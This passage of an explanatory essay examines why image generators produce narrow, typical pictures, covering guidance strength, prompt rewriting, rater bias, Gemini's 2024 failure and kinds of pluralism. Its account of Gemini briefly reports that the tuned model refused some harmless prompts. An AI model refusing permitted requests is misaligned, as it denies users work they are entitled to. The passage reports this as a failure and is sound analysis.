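In the caption example, a songbird picture is five times as likely as a penguin picture to be captioned "a bird". Guidance raises this factor to the power 1 + w, so songbirds would outnumber penguins by 60 to 1 at w = 0, 300 to 1 at w = 1 and 1,500 to 1 at w = 2. If people used "a bird" equally often for every species, the ratio would stay at 12 to 1 at any guidance strength. Guidance can therefore turn a habit of caption writers into nearly uniform output, even without preference training.

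Experiments confirm that stronger guidance reduces variety. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), researchers raised the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5, and the Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell. The model itself did not change, so its data and training cannot explain the fall. The experiment does not show how much of the lost variety is due to guidance in a commercial system, where developers may also have used preference optimization.

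*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that strong guidance early in image generation reduces overall variety, while strong guidance late makes details more alike. In one test with late guidance, different pictures of a futuristic city had nearly identical flying cars. Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025), strong guidance reduced variety mainly through its effect on broad shapes and colours. Applying it more strongly to fine detail improved quality without the same loss of variety.

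### Rewritten prompts

Some commercial systems have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users usually cannot turn this off, and on the ordinary website they may not see the new prompt.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, has 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Each scene appears once in English without a location and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts.

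The researchers measured flattening, the use of a narrow vocabulary for a place whatever the topic. Their score averages the share of added words that are distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive added words. For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77 to 96% of prompts contained at least one of these ten words. The systems added snow and pine trees to Finnish scenes even when the subject was politics or advertising. Pyramids and sphinxes were among the most distinctive additions for Egypt.

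To test whether rewriting prompts changes the pictures, the researchers gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to SDXL and Flux 2, two image models that don't rewrite prompts. The test covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers scored the descriptions for flattening. With the rewritten prompts, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2.

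On these figures, rewriting prompts accounts for only about 13% of the final score, but this probably understates its role in stereotyping. The score also counts distinctive words unrelated to culture, and these made up most of the words that were distinctive only in pictures made from the original prompts. Rewriting added kangaroos and the outback to Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones to British ones. India was a partial exception, since the image models produced bindis and curry without rewriting.

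An earlier audit of DALL-E 3 also shows that both prompt rewriting and the image model contribute. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, requested pictures of couples cooking and groups playing soccer in 208 countries. The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the rewritten cooking prompts, and 53% of the cooking pictures showed traditional clothing. For soccer, the word appeared in 4% of the rewritten prompts, but 27% of the pictures showed traditional clothing. The image model probably added much of the traditional clothing in the soccer pictures, although a rewritten prompt could have described a garment without using that word.

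*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) seems at first to contradict WORLDVIEW. The researchers gave several OpenAI systems the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each. They identified the main landmark in every picture and rewritten prompt, and found more variety in the rewritten prompts than in the pictures. One image model, GPT Image 1, put St. Stephen's Cathedral in the foreground 97% of the time.

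Urman and colleagues compared pictures from original prompts with pictures from rewritten ones, while the Vienna study compared rewritten prompts with the pictures made from them. Both results would occur if rewriting narrowed a request and the image model then narrowed it further.

The two studies also measured variety differently. The Vienna researchers counted only the first landmark named in each prompt and the one in the foreground of each picture. If the rewritten prompts all listed the cathedral, the opera house and a palace, but in different orders, they would appear varied. Urman and colleagues would count the repeated names as flattening if the same names also appeared in prompts about unrelated topics.

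Rewriting prompts might even increase variety when many people make the same request. In the Vienna study, GPT Image 1 produced the least varied landmarks of any system when it received the prompt directly. Pictures were more varied when GPT-4o rewrote the prompt first, but GPT-4o may also have used a smaller image model whose output was already more varied. Raters can still influence rewriting, because developers commonly use human preferences to train the language models that rewrite prompts.

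### Isolating the raters' share

To measure how much typicality bias contributes, researchers would need to change only the raters' labels. They could fine-tune one base model, make two copies, and put both through the same preference optimization, with the same prompts, preference pairs and KL penalty but different labels.

One group of people would judge which outputs were equally good, and another would rate how typical each one was. A third group would then choose between the outputs in each pair. The first copy of the model would learn from those choices unchanged. For the second copy, the researchers would adjust the choices on equally good pairs so that the more typical output won exactly half the time. Pairs with a clear difference in quality would keep their original choices.

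The researchers would then give both copies underspecified prompts, without rewriting them and with the same guidance for images. Suppose the fine-tuned model had a Vendi score of 2.8, the copy trained on the original labels scored 1.7, and the copy trained on adjusted labels scored 2.3. Typicality bias would then account for 0.6 of the 1.1 points lost during preference optimization, or about 55%. The researchers would need several training runs to show that the difference was not due to chance.

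A third copy of the model could learn from labels that favour the less typical output by the same margin. If its output also narrowed, but around a different kind of bird, the cause would be that training amplifies any consistent preference. If only the original labels caused a large loss of variety, typicality itself would matter.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues wrote that no existing study separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data, and their own comparison did not vary the labels while keeping everything else fixed. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) comes close. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe it as selecting preference pairs by rarity as well as quality. It can be used to test whether rewarding rare answers increases variety. However, it adds a preference for rarity instead of removing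 a measured bias towards typical answers, so it cannot show how much human raters have reduced variety.

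## When a typical answer helps and when it hides the rest

Narrow output is sometimes fine, whatever causes it. A songbird may be the best choice for someone who needs one small picture of a bird, even if everyone else who asks gets a songbird too. Whether narrow output is a problem depends largely on how many pictures the user sees and whether the model can draw something else on request.

### The case for a typical default

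People, and children especially, recognize typical things faster than unusual ones. Quick recognition matters more than variety for phone icons, which are a few millimetres wide, and for road signs, which drivers have only a second or two to read. An unusual example can also mislead, because people assume that someone chose it for a reason, so a penguin on the sign for a bird reserve would probably make visitors expect penguins.

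For similar reasons, a teacher explaining the word "bird" to small children would sensibly start with a robin. But children who see only robins might not realize that a penguin is a bird.

A typical answer is also a reasonable guess when a request is vague. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. A predictable default is easy to correct, too. A designer who knows that "a bird" produces a songbird can type "a penguin" instead.

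### The case for coverage

The same people have to correct a default every time. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed a Canadian man of Asian descent who would have to describe himself in each request to see someone like him, while many other Canadians could just ask for "a Canadian". People also cannot ask for things they have never heard of, so a default matters most to those who know least about a category.

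Pictures can change what people believe is common. Kay and colleagues estimated that one set of pictures has a 7% weight in what people believe afterwards. If earlier belief has the rest, someone who thought that 20% of an occupation's workers were women and then saw only men would lower the estimate to 18.6%. That shift is small, but people see many sets of pictures.

According to Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, a study published in *Nature* in February 2024 found that people who saw men and women in stereotypical roles had stronger gender biases three days later than before, while people who read biased text did not. Gender stereotypes are socially charged, so pictures of songbirds may not change beliefs about birds to the same degree.

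The problem gets worse when many people use the same model. Suppose ten illustrators each draw a songbird 60% of the time when asked for a bird. If they work independently, the chance that all ten draw songbirds is about 0.6%. If ten people instead use a model that always draws songbirds, the chance is 100%. Different illustrators' habits partly offset one another, but a popular model repeats the same bias for everyone who uses it.

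Pictures that are each reasonable can together give a false impression. According to Science News Explores, Ria Kalluri, a PhD student at Stanford, and her colleagues reported in 2023 that Stable Diffusion depicted flight attendants only as women and software developers only as men. In the United States, about two in five flight attendants are men and about one in five software developers are women, so the pictures left out both groups.

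### One picture or four

To see how much a typical default gains and loses, suppose the invented bird mix now describes what users want when they type "a bird": 60% want a songbird, 25% an eagle, 10% a duck and 5% a penguin. A user is satisfied if at least one of the pictures shows the kind they want.

If a model draws one picture, the share of satisfied users is

Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of users who want each kind and qᵢ is how often the model draws it. Always drawing a songbird satisfies 60%. Drawing each kind in proportion to demand satisfies 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 44%, because the model often draws a duck for someone who wanted a songbird. No mix can beat 60%, since every picture moved from songbirds to another kind pleases fewer people than it disappoints.

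With n pictures drawn independently, the share becomes

Σ pᵢ(1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ).

The table compares three ways to fill the screen. In the last column, the model draws a different kind each time, starting with the most popular.

| Pictures shown | All songbirds | Independent draws in proportion to demand | All different, most popular first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 85% |
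| 3 | 60% | 74% | 95% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Typicality and coverage therefore conflict strongly when users see one picture, but not when they see four. Even with two, replacing the second songbird with an eagle satisfies another quarter of users and makes no one worse off.

Independent draws do worse than deliberately different ones because they produce repeats. Changing the mix hardly helps, since even the best mix for four independent draws would satisfy only about 82% of users. Drawing in proportion also serves some users much better than others. With four pictures, someone who wants a songbird gets one 97% of the time, compared with only 19% for someone who wants a penguin. To do better, the system has to plan the pictures as a set, so that the second depends on what the first shows.

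Unlike the users in this example, many people who type "a bird" would accept any bird. If half of users did and the rest wanted the same mix as before, a single songbird would satisfy 80% of users and a single proportional draw 72%, so the default's advantage would halve. It would be smaller still for "a flight attendant", since few people who type that need the person to be a woman. The 2025 user study of stereotyped images also found no clear overall preference for them. Users may therefore lose least from variety in pictures of people, where the case for coverage is strongest.

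The example also has only four kinds of bird. Four pictures cannot cover 11,000 species, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A set with a robin, a sparrow, a finch and a wren shows four species, but they are all small birds, so it would still disappoint anyone who wanted an eagle.

### A narrow default and a narrow range

A model that nearly always draws a songbird when asked for "a bird" has a narrow default, which can be a sensible choice. If it also responds to "a penguin" with a songbird or a poorly drawn penguin, it has a narrow range, and users don't get what they want even when they ask for it explicitly.

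Kalluri's team found cases where image generators of the time failed to depict something atypical even when asked for it. When the researchers asked DALL-E for a disabled person leading a meeting, it showed a visibly disabled person watching someone else lead. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a poor white person, almost all the people it depicted had dark skin. These models are several generations old, so the examples illustrate the failure but are little evidence about current products. Mannering and colleagues produced a similar failure when they optimized pictures of "an unattractive face" for a reward model's score and the faces became attractive.

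A model asked for "a bird" may never draw a penguin because it defaults to other birds or because it cannot draw penguins. Measuring how varied its answers are cannot distinguish these two problems. A researcher would also have to ask for each kind of bird by name and count how often the model drew it correctly. If the model drew penguins well on request, its developer could change the default without teaching it anything new about penguins. If it could not draw them at all, showing four pictures instead of one would not help.

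A narrow default is much less harmful when the model can depict a wide range of examples on request, because users can correct it with a word or two. That doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for, or people who see the pictures without having chosen the prompt, such as a child looking at a worksheet with whatever picture the teacher accepted.

### Asking, offering a set or using context

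When a request is vague, a model could ask what the user wants. Suppose that answering the question takes the user 5 seconds and that a wrong picture wastes 20. If a songbird is right 60% of the time, guessing wastes 0.4 × 20, or 8 seconds on average, so asking is better. If half of users would accept any bird, guessing wastes only 4 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes to answer the question.

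OpenAI's 2025 rules described the same trade-off in words. Models were to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually they should attempt the task and mention what further information would help. The rules illustrated this with several requests:

- For a Valentine's card to the user's husband, the model should ask about tone and shared memories, since a completely generic card would be of little use.
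- For popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user might mean another one.
- For the roster of "the giants", it should ask which of three teams the user means, unless its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan.

These rules are general, so applying them to pictures takes some interpretation. A request for "a bird" seems closest to the Rochester case, so the model could draw a songbird and offer other kinds. Asking which kind the user wants would make more sense if the user were about to print ten thousand posters.

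Another example shows why pictures are harder than text. When a user asked what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, the rules counted the reply "you should ask her" as a mistake. The model could avoid guessing the nurse's gender by leaving out the pronoun. A picture of a nurse usually has to show a particular person, so the image model has to choose a gender.

The rules also distinguished what a typical user wants from the most typical answer. In creative tasks, models were not supposed to always choose the most predictable option. If a user wanted a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas property, the model was supposed to offer several, including "The House Always Wins". The rules marked "Vegas living" as a cliché. The average person who asks for something witty wants something unusual, so assuming an average user can be a reason to avoid the most typical answer. A reward model that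 scored typical names highly would work against this rule.

The podcast answer is also an example of a varied set. Unlike a question, a varied set doesn't require users to know what they want, and it can include possibilities they would not have thought to request. However, sets take up space and time, and later items can be worse, as Liu, Xu and colleagues found with long lists of answers. Sets also don't work when a program inserts the output directly into a web page. For such uses, OpenAI's rules told models to produce exactly what was requested without asking questions, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous.

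Context can show which example a person wants. Someone who has spent an hour writing about Antarctica and asks for a bird probably wants a penguin. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The revision added a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

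Personalization based on memory also has risks. A user who once asked for penguins may then get only penguins, which replaces one narrow default with another. If the model relies on a fact such as nationality, it may substitute a stereotype for the user's preference, as prompt rewriting sometimes does. The model can more safely rely on what the user has said about this picture than on the groups they belong to.

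### When developers impose variety

Developers can also build variety into the system without asking the user. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the practice, describes several of OpenAI's attempts. In July 2022, the company began adjusting DALL-E 2 requests that described people without specifying race or gender, so that results would reflect the diversity of the world's population. In December 2023, Derek Leben obtained instructions from GPT-4 that went further, directing it to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later.

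When each user sees one picture, drawing every kind equally often adds variety but satisfies fewer users. In the bird example, it would satisfy 25% of users, compared with 44% for proportional draws and 60% for always drawing songbirds. However, someone who wanted a penguin would have the same chance as everyone else of getting what they wanted. If each user saw four independent pictures, equal draws would satisfy 68%, still fewer than proportional draws. These figures assume that each user wants a particular kind of bird, so they overstate the loss for people who are happy with any.

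Google's image generator is the best-documented failure of imposed variety. In February 2024, three weeks after launching image generation in its Gemini app, the company stopped the app from producing pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained why in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature partly to avoid showing only one type of person, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want a range of people.

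But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." When one user asked for the crew of Apollo 11, the result showed a white man, a Black man and a woman, according to Science News Explores. The real crew were three white men. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, as should a request for people in particular historical or cultural settings.

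Gemini's problem was partly its limited range. Its defaults for people had become broader, but it could not reliably produce some of the pictures that users specified. A model that defaults to variety and one that defaults to songbirds can therefore fail in the same way, by giving the default more weight than the request. Raghavan's post does not explain how the tuning worked or how often it went wrong, so we cannot tell from it whether more careful tuning would have succeeded.

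The simplest remedy is to vary only what the request leaves open. "A football player" leaves the player's ethnicity open, while "the crew of Apollo 11" settles it implicitly. To apply this rule, the system needs information about who flew on Apollo 11. Adding variety to every prompt that mentions people ignores that information. Many prompts leave some traits open and largely settle others. "A medieval English king" leaves open the king's age, build and expression, but not much about his ancestry.

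OpenAI moved towards this approach in March 2025. According to Popular AI, the company acknowledged that its image generator's demographic choices might not match a particular culture or place, and that the generator should follow users' explicit preferences. The company still aimed to show people beyond the most common groups.

Unrequested changes can also cause problems unrelated to demographics. The same article cites a study in which 1,891 participants wrote more than 18,000 prompts. When participants tried to reproduce a target picture, automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. They had a specific picture to match, so additions were likely to get in their way. The result does not show that rewriting harms vague requests such as "a bird", where the system has to add something.

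### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers face similar choices when a language model answers questions on which people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model could represent a variety of views. They define these for text but expect the definitions to extend to other outputs. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable.

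| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | In the bird example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Shows one picture of each kind |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects an attribute or perspective it is given | Draws a penguin when asked for one |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Draws a songbird 60% of the time and a penguin 5% |

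Steerable pluralism is the best minimum standard for depiction. It corresponds to a wide range of depictions being available on request, and no argument for typical defaults justifies ignoring an explicit request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalization under steerable pluralism because it steers a model towards one user's values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can erase differences among the people it is meant to represent. A model that drew the same beard and clothes for every request for "a Bangladeshi person" would be only superficially steerable.

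For vague requests, Overton pluralism fits best when the user can see several pictures. A written answer can combine several views, but a single picture of a songbird, an eagle, a duck and a penguin would suit almost nobody who asked for "a bird". The approach also requires deciding which answers are reasonable. In text, a poor decision can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Giving a penguin equal space in a set of four birds is less of a problem, because a penguin is certainly a bird, but viewers might conclude that penguins are as common as songbirds.

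Distributional pluralism works well for pictures that people see one at a time but in large numbers, such as illustrations of flight attendants. Most users don't need a particular kind of person, so variety does them little harm, and seeing many of these pictures may affect what viewers believe. It works poorly for icons and signs, because a road sign that showed a penguin in one town out of twenty would confuse drivers.

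The difficulty is choosing what the distribution should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should state whose judgements define success, whether those of the whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. For pictures, the distribution could also match the things depicted instead of people's answers. For a request to draw a bird, matching what users want would produce mostly songbirds. Matching the number of living birds would produce many chickens, and matching the number of species would produce a different species in almost every picture.

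Matching people's answers also reproduces their biases. A model that perfectly matched the human storytellers in Finkley and colleagues' comparison would still favour male animals by about three to one. A developer who wanted female animals to appear as often as male ones would have to use the sex ratio of real animals as the reference instead of the stories people write.
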